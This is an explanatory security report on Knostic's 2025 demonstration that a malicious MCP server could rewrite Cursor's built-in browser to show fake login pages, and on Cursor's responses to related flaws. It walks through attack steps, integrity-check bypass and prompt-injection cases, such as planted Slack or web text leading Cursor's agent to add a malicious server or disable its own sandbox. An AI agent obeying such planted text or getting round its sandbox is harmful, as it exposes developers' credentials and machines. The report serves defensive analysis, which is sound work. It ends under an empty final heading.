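# Knostic's 2025 demonstration that a malicious MCP server could hijack Cursor's built-in browser

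## Cursor, its built-in browser and MCP servers in autumn 2025

In November 2025 Knostic, which sells security software for AI coding tools, showed that a malicious add-on could rewrite part of the code editor Cursor and put fake login pages in the editor's built-in browser. The add-on was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Munis described the attack for Knostic in *MCP Hijacking of Cursor’s New Browser*. It was a proof of concept with no real victims, and it required a developer to enable the server first.

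Cursor is a code editor made by Anysphere. It looks and behaves much like Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), because Anysphere built it by modifying VS Code's published source code. Most of what Anysphere added is AI. The central feature is an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps, reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. Cursor dates from 2023, and by 2026 it had more than 50,000 business customers and a reported million or more daily users, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*.

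SpaceX now owns Cursor. The companies signed a binding agreement for the $60 billion purchase in June 2026, which is when The Stack dates the purchase itself, but the deal took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. On 30 November 2026 SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, previously the name of a separate coding agent that ran in a text-only terminal window. Anysphere continues as a subsidiary, and SpaceX describes the core of the desktop app as unchanged, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*.

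SpaceX also announced that it had rewritten the product from scratch, though this seems to be true of only one part. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), reported that the rewrite centres on the Agents Window, a separate view for running many agents at once, which no longer depends on VS Code's internals. The code editor remains, presumably still based on VS Code. In autumn 2025 everything was still called Cursor.

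### An editor made of web technology

Browsers tightly restrict JavaScript, the programming language that makes web pages interactive, so an ordinary page cannot read the files on a visitor's disk. VS Code and Cursor run JavaScript under much looser limits because both are built on Electron, a framework for making desktop programs with web technology. Electron combines a browser engine, which draws the editor's window as if it were a web page, with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser and lets it open files and start other programs.

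Much of the editor therefore sits on the disk as JavaScript files that it loads and runs at startup. Anyone who can change those files can change the editor without touching its compiled machine code, and the changed code has the same access as the editor. In *Deep Dive*, another Knostic post, Goldberg attributes the problem to the lack of effective isolation between Node.js and the rest of the computer. Code that gets into Node.js can read and write files, replace other extensions, and arrange to load again after a restart. His deliberately mild demonstration added a badge reading "MALICIOUS" to the editor's list of extensions. He says this class of weakness is old in Electron programs and also affects Windsurf, another AI editor derived from VS Code.

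Goldberg's phrase "full system privileges" slightly overstates the editor's access. A desktop editor normally runs with the permissions of the person who opened it, not an administrator's. That access is still serious for a developer, whose account can usually read their source code, access keys and saved credentials.

He got his code in through an extension, an add-on program that a user installs into VS Code or an editor derived from it, for instance to support another programming language. Extensions are very common, and their code runs as soon as the editor loads them.

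VS Code has an integrity check that detects tampering by comparing the program's files with recorded fingerprints, which are short values computed from each file's contents that change if the file changes. If a file covered by the check doesn't match its fingerprint, VS Code warns the user that the installation is corrupt and should be reinstalled. The check detects changes but does not prevent them. The fingerprints are themselves stored in a file in the installation, so an attacker who can rewrite the program may be able to rewrite them to match, as Goldberg did. The check also covers only some files, and Munis found that it did not cover the features Cursor had added to VS Code.

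### How an MCP server starts, and what the user approves

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application. One server might let the agent query a company database, and another might let it read bug reports. Some servers run remotely, and the editor reaches them over the internet. A local server, the kind Knostic used in its demonstration, runs on the developer's own computer.

To add a local server, the developer (or an installer acting for the developer) puts an entry in a configuration file with the server's name, the program Cursor should launch and its parameters. Cursor also lets people install servers from a link. According to Proofpoint, a security company that examined these links, when the user clicks one, the browser offers to open Cursor, which then shows a dialogue with the server's name and parameters. If the user accepts and nothing on the machine blocks the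 program, it can run. Proofpoint saw no way to skip the click or the acceptance in default configurations.

Three separate moments follow, and much of the argument about Knostic's demonstration turns on keeping them apart.

1. **Approving the connection.** Every MCP connection needs the user's approval, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. At this point the user can see what the server is called and how Cursor will launch it. The dialogue does not reveal what the program will do.
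2. **Starting the program.** Cursor launches the server as an ordinary process with the user's permissions, then requests its list of tools, so that the agent will know what is on offer. The server's code is already running when it answers. No model has yet chosen to use any tool.
3. **Approving a tool call.** Later, when the agent wants to use one of those tools, Cursor asks the user again, each time, unless the user has put the tool on a list of pre-approved ones.

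Approval of tool calls governs only what passes through the protocol, even though it seems the strictest of these controls because it recurs and concerns specific actions. For example, a server whose only tool converts dates could copy files out of the developer's home folder while starting up, and refusing every date conversion would not prevent that. Knostic's server acted at the tool-list stage, before there was any call to approve.

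This is why Munis tells developers to think of an MCP server as "a program you install on your computer that can do anything". The risk is largely the same as with any downloaded software, but a developer who would hesitate over an unknown installer may see an MCP server as a setting, a few lines in a file that give the agent one more ability.

Opening a stranger's project can raise a similar problem, since the project may contain its own settings and instructions. VS Code guards against this with workspace trust, a prompt that lets the user open a new project in a restricted mode. Cursor supports workspace trust but leaves it off by default, and restricted mode breaks Cursor's AI features. Cursor recommends opening untrusted projects in a basic text editor instead.

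### The built-in browser

Web developers switch between an editor and a browser throughout the day. Cursor put a browser inside its editor and gave its agent control of it. The feature appeared as a beta in version 1.7 and reached general release in version 2.0, on 29 October 2025. Version 2.0 also let developers embed the browser in the editor's window. Cursor's announcement of that version, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, says that developers could now also select an element on a page and send its details to the agent. The feature had been out of beta for about two weeks when the trade publication CSO reported Knostic's work on 13 November, according to allenarch.dev (2025).

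The agent can do nearly everything in this browser that a person can. Cursor's manual page, *Browser*, lists visiting addresses, clicking, filling in and submitting forms, scrolling and taking screenshots. The agent can also read the page's error log and monitor the network requests it sends. For example, the agent might write a sign-up form, open it, fill it with test data, see an error and fix the code without the developer leaving the editor.

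Testing a site often requires logging in. Cursor's browser keeps cookies, the small records a website uses to recognise a returning visitor, and other site data between sessions, so developers can stay logged in. It stores this data separately for each workspace (roughly, each project folder), so a login from one project does not carry over to another. Saved logins are convenient, but they make the browser a more valuable target than a simple preview pane, because over weeks of work it may hold live sessions for a company's internal tools. Logging in through the browser also gets people used to typing passwords into a panel of their code editor, a habit that a fake login page exploits.

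Cursor protects each browser session with a randomly generated authentication token and gives each tab a random identifier to stop tabs from interfering with one another. The company says several outside auditors have reviewed the integration. Business customers can restrict which sites the agent opens by itself, but Cursor acknowledges that links, redirects and scripts on a permitted page can still lead to a forbidden one.

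All of these measures control how pages, tabs and the agent reach one another, and they work only while the code that enforces them, which is part of the editor, is intact. According to the same manual page, an MCP server "running as an extension" controls the browser, so that server is itself an add-on of the kind described above, although Cursor supplies it. If someone alters it, a random identifier for each tab offers little protection. A list of permitted sites offers little protection either, because a fake page can be drawn over a genuine one without the browser loading another site.

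### Hostile programs and hostile text

By default, the agent needs approval for each action in the browser. A user can list actions that don't need approval, or turn on auto-run, which lets the agent act without asking. Cursor recommends manual approval and warns against using auto-run with untrusted code or unfamiliar websites. But in 2026, an update to its command-line tool began suggesting that users leave auto-run on once they had enabled it three times in a row. Cursor's *Canvases* says this was "to help avoid endless approval loops". Approving dozens of prompts is tedious, and users may pay little attention to the later ones.

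The main reason for caution about auto-run is prompt injection, in which an AI model treats text planted in material it reads as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI agent to paste a private file into a form. The model receives the developer's request and the page's contents together as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow. Cursor lists prompt injection first among the reasons for its guardrails, and describes the settings that let commands run unprompted as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

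Prompt injection works only if the agent comes across the hostile text, the model follows it, and the user approves the resulting action or has auto-run switched on. A model that is better at ignoring planted instructions makes the attack more likely to fail. Knostic's malicious server was a program that ran its own code without involving the model once the developer had started it, so the model's quality made no difference. Turning auto-run off, which Munis sensibly recommends in general, would not by itself have stopped a server that the developer had already enabled.

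A successful prompt injection may also end with hostile code running on the machine, because an agent that edits files and runs commands can install software. Goldberg argues that malicious prompts and rules (a project's standing instructions for the agent) could deliver the same kind of code that he delivered with an extension. Several of Cursor's defaults make this harder. The agent can change most project files freely, but it needs approval to change configuration files, presumably including the one that lists MCP servers. Terminal commands also need approval or run under restrictions. Since version 2.0, commands on macOS that the user has not pre-approved run in a sandbox, where they can read and write the project's files but have no internet access. However, if a developer has set a project to reload automatically whenever a file changes, the agent's edits may run before anyone has read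 them. The sandbox also doesn't cover local MCP servers that the developer has enabled, because they are separate programs, and the one that Munis built could do anything its user could.

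## What Knostic demonstrated in November 2025

Knostic published two demonstrations against Cursor in November 2025, and both rewrote the editor's code. Imri Goldberg's demonstration used an extension and did no harm. Dor Munis's used an MCP server and collected login details through a fake page.

### The badge

Goldberg published his demonstration at the start of the month. His extension ran JavaScript inside the open editor and took control of the displayed list of extensions, adding a "MALICIOUS" badge. A developer would look there for a suspicious extension, so an attacker who controls the list could presumably hide one.

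The work took patience but no secret knowledge. Cursor's code is compressed, with most names shortened to a few letters that change from one build to the next. Goldberg inspected the running interface and looked up the matching element in VS Code's published source to find where to insert his code. An attacker would probably have to repeat some of this for new versions. When Goldberg changed the file, the integrity check detected it and the editor reported a corrupt installation until he replaced the recorded fingerprint.

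Goldberg published the steps and told readers to try them only on an isolated test machine. He wrote that an MCP server could deliver the same kind of code, but he demonstrated only the extension.

### From the tool list to a fake login page

Munis supplied the MCP version. *Rogue MCP servers can take over Cursor's built-in browser* (Constantin, 2025), which covered it for CSO, added comments from Munis and some details of the fake page.

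1. The developer downloads the server, adds it to Cursor's configuration and enables it. Cursor launches it as a program.
2. Cursor requests the server's list of tools. This sets off a script in the server, which finds an extension that Cursor itself supplies and rewrites the part that handles the built-in browser. Cursor gives no warning.
3. The developer restarts Cursor. The altered code has been on the disk since the previous step, but Cursor needs a restart to load it.
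4. The developer or the agent opens a browser tab. The altered code makes Cursor run the attacker's script inside the page, and it does this for every tab from then on.
5. The script wipes the page and puts a login form in its place, while the address stays the same.
6. The developer fills in the form, which sends the name and password to a remote server.

Munis attached his code where Cursor handles each tab's identifier, which was a convenient place to reach every tab.

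### A developer testing a company web app

Suppose a developer at an insurance company is working on the portal where customers file claims. She wants Cursor's agent to read bug reports, so she adds an MCP server that she found online, and it works as advertised. The next morning she starts Cursor, opens the test version of the portal in the built-in browser and sees what looks like the company's login form. She isn't suspicious, because test sites often log people out and the address is correct. When she enters her password, it is sent to the attacker.

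Checking the address, the usual advice against phishing, wouldn't expose this attack. The check normally works because a phisher has to put the fake page on their own site, at a different address. Here Cursor loaded the portal from the company's server, and the script changed the page after it arrived. An encrypted connection wouldn't help either, since encryption protects the page only on its way to the browser. Even a password manager that recognises sites by their address, if she could use one in this browser, would offer to fill in the real password.

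A real attacker would need a form that looked right to the developer, which shouldn't be hard for a script that can read the genuine page before replacing it. The attacker might not even need her password, because the browser saves the cookies that keep her logged in, and Constantin notes that an attacker could go after those too. Munis did not demonstrate cookie theft. An attacker would gain little if the developer had only a half-built page with invented test data open, but could gain a great deal from a live session on an internal service.

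The fake form will appear even if she also reads every tool request and refuses them all. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. But by the time Cursor asks whether the agent may open a bug report, it has already requested the tool list, and the malicious server has already changed the browser. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that criminals have since used the same timing, with fake MCP servers that launched malware before the first tool call.

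The tool list itself is not dangerous. The files were changed by the server, a program already running on the developer's computer. This contradicts the blogger kai_security_ai (2026), who wrote in *The Fourth Layer* that the attack needs no code execution and that a server's response to the tool list request can modify the developer's environment. Munis chose to have the server act when it received that request, but he could presumably have had it act as soon as it started.

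### What the attack needed, and how good the evidence is

The developer had to install and enable the server, then restart Cursor. The restart is a small obstacle, since most people close their editor sooner or later. Persuading someone to install the server is harder, and Knostic did not test it. Munis gives no success rate and reports no victims. Attackers have many places to plant such a server, though. Most makers of code editors keep a directory of vetted MCP servers, according to Constantin, but users can also add servers from elsewhere by hand.

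Munis's attack didn't require the attacker to deceive a language model or control a website. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes flaws in the built-in browsers of five AI coding tools, but attacks using those flaws start from a malicious page.

Munis adds that changing Cursor's files required no permissions. This probably depends on how the developer installed Cursor. If only an administrator can write to the program's folder, a server running as an ordinary user should be unable to change those files, though it could still read the user's own files.

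In his short post, he withheld the exploit code for safety and named neither the version of Cursor nor the operating system he used, so nobody can repeat the test exactly from his description. Knostic also sells Kirin, a product it says protects against such attacks, and the last of the post's five tips for developers is to consider using it, so readers have reason to discount words like "catastrophic".

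The mechanism is easy to believe because harmless add-ons do much the same thing. Some extensions restyle Cursor by rewriting its internal files, and their users discuss the side effects on Cursor's forum. In one thread, *Some files were not found during startup for a new installation*, a user of version 3.9.8, a later release than the one Munis attacked, asks about error messages at startup. According to the reply that closed the thread, the errors came from a theme extension that could no longer find the file it patches. Such extensions often break after updates, according to the same reply, and people use them at their own risk.

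The thread also suggests that deleting the server would not have undone Munis's change to Cursor's code, though an update might well have overwritten it. If the developer had left the server enabled, it could have tried to make the change again.

Munis also says the same capability lets an attacker compromise the developer's whole workstation. He describes only the fake login page in detail, but the larger claim needs little proof, since the server was already running on the workstation with the developer's permissions. The browser added a way to reach accounts on other computers and a foothold that could outlast the server.

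### Was the missing integrity check to blame?

Munis emphasizes that VS Code performs integrity checks but Cursor does not perform them on "Cursor-specific features", which makes those features easier to tamper with.

The evidence supports only the narrow claim that Cursor kept VS Code's check for changes to its own files and did not extend it to the files that Munis changed. Constantin writes more broadly that VS Code checks its own files and Cursor does not, so a change to Cursor's code brings no warning. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Goldberg encountered the warning and had to get past it. Several users also complain in the forum thread *Add Toggle for "Installation appears to be corrupt" notification* that the warning appears at every launch after they install a theme. Constantin may have meant only the code that Cursor added to VS Code, which would agree with Munis. kai_security_ai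 went further and wrote that Cursor had removed the check, which these warnings also contradict.

Even if Cursor had extended its fingerprint check, Munis's server would probably still have worked. Goldberg had already shown that an attacker can replace the fingerprint along with the file, and Munis concedes in his post that the existing check "was not fully effective to begin with". Replacing the fingerprints doesn't require security expertise. Users in the forum thread recommend an extension that recalculates them, and one reports that it "works like a charm". They installed it to get rid of a nuisance, but a malicious server could secretly recalculate the fingerprints too.

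Microsoft designed the check to help with support requests. In its Visual Studio Code FAQ, the company explains that some extensions modify the editor directly, which causes faults that are hard to reproduce, and that the check lets users know they are running an unsupported version. Microsoft adds, "We are not trying to block VS Code patching," so the check can't be expected to stop an attacker who knows about it.

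The comparison with VS Code has another weak point. Munis changed an extension that comes with Cursor, but neither Knostic post shows that VS Code checks the extensions Microsoft ships with it. If it doesn't, Cursor was no worse in this respect and only had a more valuable extension to attack.

The missing check explains why Cursor gave no warning, and it saved Munis a step. But the server could change the files because it had the developer's permissions, not because the check was missing. To stop this, a check would have to keep its fingerprints where the developer's other programs can't write, and refuse to load altered code. Even then, the server could have copied the developer's source code and access keys without touching the editor.

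### A flaw in Cursor, or a hostile program at work

Whether this counts as a vulnerability in Cursor depends largely on whether the attacker gained anything beyond what the developer had already given them by running the server.

There is a good argument that the attacker gained very little. A hostile program with the user's permissions could record keystrokes or tamper with other software, and nobody would call that a flaw in the other software. The makers of these systems are fairly open about this. Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* says that an extension can do anything the editor can, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers may have direct access to the user's system. On this view, Munis installed malware on a test machine and it did what any program with those permissions could do.

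Cursor had already fixed a problem that was more clearly a flaw. In July 2025, Check Point Research reported that someone could change an MCP server's configuration after the user had approved it, and Cursor would run the new version without asking again. The user had never agreed to run that version, whereas the user in Munis's demonstration had agreed to run the program that attacked her, though without knowing what it would do.

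The case against Cursor rests on developers not knowing what an added server can do. A developer who adds a server to read bug reports thinks she has agreed only to that, and the prompts before each tool call encourage her to think that she controls what it does. A Model Context Protocol proposal on installing local servers raises the same worry, that people get used to running anything labeled "MCP server" without looking at it properly. Cursor also chose to put a browser with saved logins into an editor whose code its add-ons could rewrite. The weaknesses of such editors were already well known, so Cursor could have anticipated that someone would try this.

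Munis calls the attack new but says the underlying issues are old, and he credits earlier researchers, including Johann Rehberger. He added the route through an MCP server and made the built-in browser the target.

He told CSO that people should treat MCP servers "exactly like VS Code extensions" for security purposes, because both run on the developer's computer with the editor's permissions. The comparison gives considerable support to the view that nothing in Cursor was broken, since an extension is allowed to do anything the editor can. But it also implies that MCP servers need the precautions developed for extensions. Microsoft scans each extension for malware before publishing it in its marketplace, asks users whether they trust a new publisher, and removes extensions confirmed to be malicious from users' machines. None of these protections apply to a server that a developer downloads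 from a stranger's page and adds by hand.

Based on the facts Knostic published, it seems fairer to call this a weak design than a "vulnerability", if that word means a broken security boundary, because Cursor had no boundary between an enabled local server and the developer's files. Cursor largely inherited this design from VS Code and made its consequences worse by adding the browser.

Others were less careful about the label. Dark Reading, another security publication, called it a "Cursor issue" in its headline, which OffSeq's *Cursor Issue Paves Way for Credential-Stealing Attacks* (2025) reproduces. OffSeq, which tracks security threats, classified it as a vulnerability but rated its severity low. kai_security_ai wrongly gave it a number from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-27180, and wrongly dated Knostic's research to February 2026. That number belongs to a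 flaw in MajorDoMo, an unrelated home-automation product, as NVD's *CVE-2026-27180 Detail* shows. Neither Munis nor Constantin gives a CVE number for the attack on Cursor, though Munis says that Knostic notified the company before publishing.

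## How Cursor answered this and similar reports, 2025 to 2026

Cursor does not seem to have answered Knostic in public. Munis gives no date for Knostic's notice to the company and reports no reply. In his article for CSO, Constantin quotes nobody from Cursor but lists its standing advice on MCP servers, which is to install them only from trusted developers, check what data they will access, give them access keys with restricted permissions, and audit the code of any server used for a critical integration. OffSeq's entry on Dark Reading's story about the attack also contains no comment from Cursor.

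Cursor also does not appear to have announced a fix, obtained a CVE number for the attack, or extended its integrity check to the files that Munis changed. In February 2026 kai_security_ai wrote that Cursor had still not added such checks, but the blogger relied on Knostic's disclosure and did not test a newer version. Cursor may have fixed the problem without announcing it. Its release notes did not mention the July 2025 fix for the flaw that Check Point Research had reported, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that Munis's attack still works.

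The best guide to Cursor's view is how it answered other researchers, though none of those answers concerned Knostic.

### Flaws that got around the user's approval

Cursor usually acted fast on flaws that let an attacker run something the user had not agreed to. The research group AimLabs reported one such flaw, CurXecute, in July 2025. Text planted in a Slack message could lead Cursor's agent to add a malicious MCP server to the configuration, and Cursor launched the server before the user could reject the edit. CyberScoop's *Cursor’s AI coding agent morphed ‘into local shell’ with one-line prompt attack* reports that Cursor patched the flaw one day after AimLabs reported it, as part of version 1.3.

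Users probably waited longer than a day for the CurXecute fix. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, date version 1.3 to 29 July, three weeks after AimLabs's report, and Tenable lists the later version 1.3.9 as the one that fixed the flaw. Charikov and his colleagues also found MCPoison, the flaw involving changed configurations that Check Point reported, and Cursor fixed it within two weeks. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

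The third flaw, CVE-2025-64106, affected the dialogue that asks users to approve installing an MCP server from a link. The security company Cyata found that a crafted link could make the dialogue appear to offer Playwright, a popular tool for automating browsers, while hiding the command that Cursor would really run. The attack required the victim to click the link and accept the installation. Cursor patched the flaw within two days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) lists 2.0 as the fixed version.

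A similar problem with the same dialogue lasted longer in 2026. In *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability*, Utevsky (2026) showed that the dialogue displayed a server's command in a single-line box, so an attacker could push the harmful part out of view. Cursor closed two of Utevsky's reports as duplicates, one of them because an internal report from 27 April already covered the cause. Closing them didn't mean Cursor refused to fix the problem, but on 15 July the trick still worked in the newest version.

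### Reports that began with something hostile

Cursor was much less receptive to reports of attacks that needed a malicious program or input to be in place already. In August 2025 it declined to fix CVE-2025-9190, which let a program already running on a Mac use permissions that the user had granted to Cursor. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the company's reason was that a local attacker fell outside its threat model, the range of attacks it designs the product to resist. Less than three months later, Knostic demonstrated its attack, in which the malicious server was also a local program.

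In the closest parallel to Knostic's work, the security company LayerX found that any installed extension could read the access keys and session tokens that Cursor keeps in a database on the developer's computer. LayerX reported this to Cursor in February 2026, according to SQ Magazine. Cursor replied that the user had already installed the extension and given it permissions, and that this was "the same trust boundary as any other local application". Cursor had not fixed the problem by 28 April.

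LayerX wants Cursor to move the keys into the operating system's protected storage and to isolate extensions from them. Isolating the extensions is probably harder, because they run inside Cursor and the operating system may not be able to tell an extension's request for a key from the editor's own.

Proofpoint's *CursorJack* describes another attack through install links, and Cursor closed this report as out of scope. The attacker could name a server after a reputable product, and Cursor showed the same warning for every server, whether it came from Cursor's own directory or a phishing page. But the dialogue did display the command and warn that the server would run commands with the user's privileges, whereas in Cyata's attack the dialogue hid the command. Cursor seems to have distinguished between a misleading dialogue and one that the user merely fails to understand. That distinction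 is coherent, but it is hard on people who approve such prompts all day.

Cursor's handling of DuneSlide was less coherent. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that could let planted text steer the agent into writing files outside its sandbox and then disable the sandbox. The developer only had to make an ordinary request that led the agent to read the text, perhaps in a web search result or through an MCP server. Cursor rejected the report after four days because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. According to Ravia, Cursor applied this exclusion even to standard servers such as the official one for Linear, a project-tracking service.

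CurXecute had also begun with planted text that arrived through an ordinary MCP server, and Cursor had patched it. Ravia's team grew out of the company whose researchers found CurXecute. The team took the new report directly to Cursor's security staff, who reopened it. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, and each received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Cursor's initial decision to close the report is difficult to defend even on its own terms, since a sandbox is meant to limit the damage when something misleads the agent.

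PromptArmor's *Securing Cursor* (2026) concerns MCP Apps, an extension of the protocol that lets a server show interactive forms and charts in the agent's chat. PromptArmor found that one of these displays could escape its container and run commands in the user's terminal. In its demonstration, a benign server passed on a customer record in which someone had entered code as their name.

PromptArmor reported this one day after Cursor introduced MCP Apps. The report went to HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, and a second analyst reviewed it before it was judged out of scope. Ravia's team also got a different answer once it reached Cursor's security staff. Some of the first decisions may therefore reflect how reviewers applied a general rule rather than a considered judgement by Cursor's engineers.

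### The git.exe report

Cursor publicly set out its shared responsibility model because of a much simpler flaw, which attackers could exploit without involving the AI model. On 15 December 2025, the security company Mindgard found that Cursor for Windows looked for Git, which developers use to track code changes, in several places, including the project the user had just opened. If the project contained a program named git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* shows this with a renamed copy of the Windows Calculator, which Cursor launches repeatedly while the project is open.

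Mindgard emailed Cursor's security address the same day and got no reply. In January it asked on LinkedIn for someone to contact. Cursor's head of security then explained that Mindgard's automated invitation to the company's private bounty programme had failed. Mindgard submitted the report again through HackerOne. Reviewers closed it the next day as informative and out of scope, but reopened it after Mindgard objected and they reproduced the problem. HackerOne confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details.

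After that, Mindgard asked for news in February, March and April, and wrote to the head of security again. It got no update, which no one disputes. It published everything on 14 July 2026, seven months after its first email. Its post gives the number of Cursor releases in that time as more than 197 in one place and more than 70 in another, so neither figure deserves much weight.

In a short forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor maintained that the flaw was out of scope. It said that customers choose the repositories, prompts, outside content, MCP servers, rules and tools they bring into the editor, while Cursor gives them controls for managing the risk. Problems that depend on one of these inputs being malicious generally fall outside its bounty programme. Cursor also admitted that "we did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and promised to improve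 its process.

The company called the conditions for the attack narrow because it worked only on Windows and only if the program had exactly the right name. Only the Windows requirement is a meaningful limit, since the attacker chooses the program's name.

Cursor recommended workspace trust for customers who expect to open malicious repositories. The Stack described Cursor's position as a denial of responsibility. That slightly overstates Cursor's statement, which dealt with the scope of the bounty programme, but the only protection it offered at the time was a setting that customers had to turn on themselves.

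It also left customers unsure whether Cursor had fixed anything. In a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, one customer said their security team had paused use of Cursor when the news broke. Press reports had quoted a Cursor spokesperson as saying the company addressed the issue on 13 July, a day before Mindgard published, and the customer's own tests suggested that a planted program no longer ran. But the customer could find no advisory from Cursor confirming the fix. The first reply linked to the statement, which did not settle the question.

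The flaw received a CVE number and a high severity rating on 17 July, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) shows. In August Cursor updated its statement to say that the editor now finds Git in a location it has checked and rejects any copy inside the open project. It advised users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor has not explained how this relates to the change its spokesperson dated to 13 July.

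### Where the shared responsibility model holds up

The table puts the reports in order of date.

| Report | Date | What had to be hostile already | First decision | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurXecute, CVE-2025-54135 | Reported 7 July 2025 | Text that the agent read | Patch | Fix in version 1.3 or 1.3.9 |
| MCPoison, CVE-2025-54136 | Reported 16 July 2025 | Someone able to edit a shared project | Patch | Fix in version 1.3 |
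| CVE-2025-9190 | Published 26 August 2025 | A program on the user's Mac | Refusal to fix | No known fix |
| CVE-2025-64106 | Published 4 November 2025 | An install link | Patch | Fix in version 2.0 |
| Mindgard on git.exe, CVE-2026-63093 | Reported 15 December 2025 | A file in the project | Out of scope | Fix confirmed in August 2026 |
| CursorJack | Tested by 19 January 2026 | An install link and the server it offered | Out of scope | No known change |
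| LayerX on stored keys | Reported February 2026 | An installed extension | User's responsibility | No fix by 28 April 2026 |
| DuneSlide, CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549 | Reported 19 February 2026 | Text that the agent read | Rejection | Fix in version 3.0 |
| PromptArmor on MCP Apps | Reported 4 March 2026 | An MCP server, or data it passed on | Out of scope | No fix by 21 April 2026 |
| Utevsky on the install dialogue | Published 15 July 2026 | An install link | Duplicate | No fix in version 3.9.8 |

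Cursor reversed its position on DuneSlide and git.exe, where the attack began with text or a file that the developer never chose to run. It has not visibly changed its position on attacks that begin with a program the developer installed or that was already on the machine, and Munis's attack is one of these. Cursor lists MCP servers among the things customers choose for themselves, so it would probably have ruled his report out of scope, and may have done so privately.

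The position is reasonable for attacks of that kind, because no editor can make a hostile program safe once the user has started it with their own permissions. A bounty programme that accepted such reports would mostly pay for demonstrations that malware works. CVE-2025-9190 is an exception. The program in that case could use permissions that macOS had given to Cursor but not to the program itself, so the attacker gained permissions they didn't already have.

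The model is weaker when it treats every input alike. Developers can at least be expected to know that enabling a local MCP server runs a program. But they open unfamiliar projects to find out what is in them. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* argues that responsibility can be shared only if the software shows users the decisions they are supposed to make, and Cursor gave no sign that opening a folder would start a program. This seems right. Mindgard also lists several Git tools whose developers had fixed the same kind of flaw, so the remedy was well known.

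"Outside content" is an even broader category. An agent may read dozens of web pages during a task, and its user can't inspect each one beforehand, so telling customers to choose pages carefully would do little to protect them. Smith describes malicious pages that could steal credentials and even get agents to turn off their own safeguards.

PromptArmor's case is also difficult for Cursor because the MCP Apps documentation guarantees that a display cannot escape its container, even when the user does not fully trust the server. Cursor chose to add the feature, so it can't fairly blame an escape on a customer's poor choice of server. The problem is clearest with a remote server, whose code runs on someone else's computer until the escape gives it a way onto the developer's. This argument adds little to Knostic's case, because nobody had promised to contain a local server.

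Workspace trust, the main control Cursor offers in response, is off by default and disables the AI features, although a company can enforce it on all its developers' machines. Its protection ends once a user trusts a project. Mindgard doubted that it would have stopped the planted git.exe, because Cursor looked for Git while still loading the project and had not publicly shown that restricted mode prevented this.

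That doubt had some basis. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reported a different flaw that let a project run commands before Cursor had checked whether the user trusted it. Workspace trust would presumably not protect a developer working on her own company's code from a server like Munis's, since she would already have marked that project as trusted.

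Cursor took three days to fix the flaw that Mascellino described, then closed the report as informative. So a report's label is a poor guide to what Cursor will do about it. Mindgard accepts that a company may set the limits of its own bounty programme, and a later fix doesn't prove that an earlier refusal to pay was wrong. Cursor doesn't always refuse reports about hostile projects. When the security company Novee showed that hidden Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically, could make a cloned project dangerous, Cursor worked with the researchers on a fix, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*.

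A decision about payment becomes a problem when it also determines how urgently the flaw is treated. Cursor fixed the DuneSlide flaws about five weeks after the researchers escalated past the reviewers. Mindgard also tried to escalate but waited months, while customers had no advisory to act on.

The model also does not specify what happens when a hostile add-on comes from Cursor's own marketplace. After a malicious extension appeared there in October 2026, Cursor acknowledged in *An update on our recent security incident* that the incident involved credentials it had issued and systems it operated.

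## Real attacks through add-ons, and which defences would stop them

In its November 2025 article on Munis's attack, CSO warned that AI coding tools were "rapidly expanding the attack surface of developer machines" and predicted that attackers would soon abuse MCP servers more widely. The fake servers that The Hacker News reported in 2026 show that this happened to some extent. But a malicious MCP server had already been stealing email two months before Munis published, and the attacker who exposed up to 5,000 Cursor users to malware in October 2026 used an extension rather than an MCP server.

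### An email server that changed after two days

The server that stole emails was postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send messages through Postmark, an email service for software developers. Its maker copied the name of an official library from Postmark Labs. The maker uploaded the server to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, on 15 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025).

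The first fifteen versions did only what they were advertised to do. Version 1.0.16 also copied every email to the developer's server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September, about two days after the first release. The security company Koi Security exposed the theft on 25 September, and the developer deleted the package from npm.

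Koi's estimate of the damage is rough. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), Koi's researcher Dardikman assumed 1,500 downloads a week, with a fifth of them in use at about 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Nobody counted actual victims, and npm's download figures include automated downloads, so the true number could be much lower.

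"The developer didn't hack anything," Dardikman wrote. Unlike Munis's server, postmark-mcp didn't have to alter other software, because its users were already sending their email through it.

### The altered Claude Code extension

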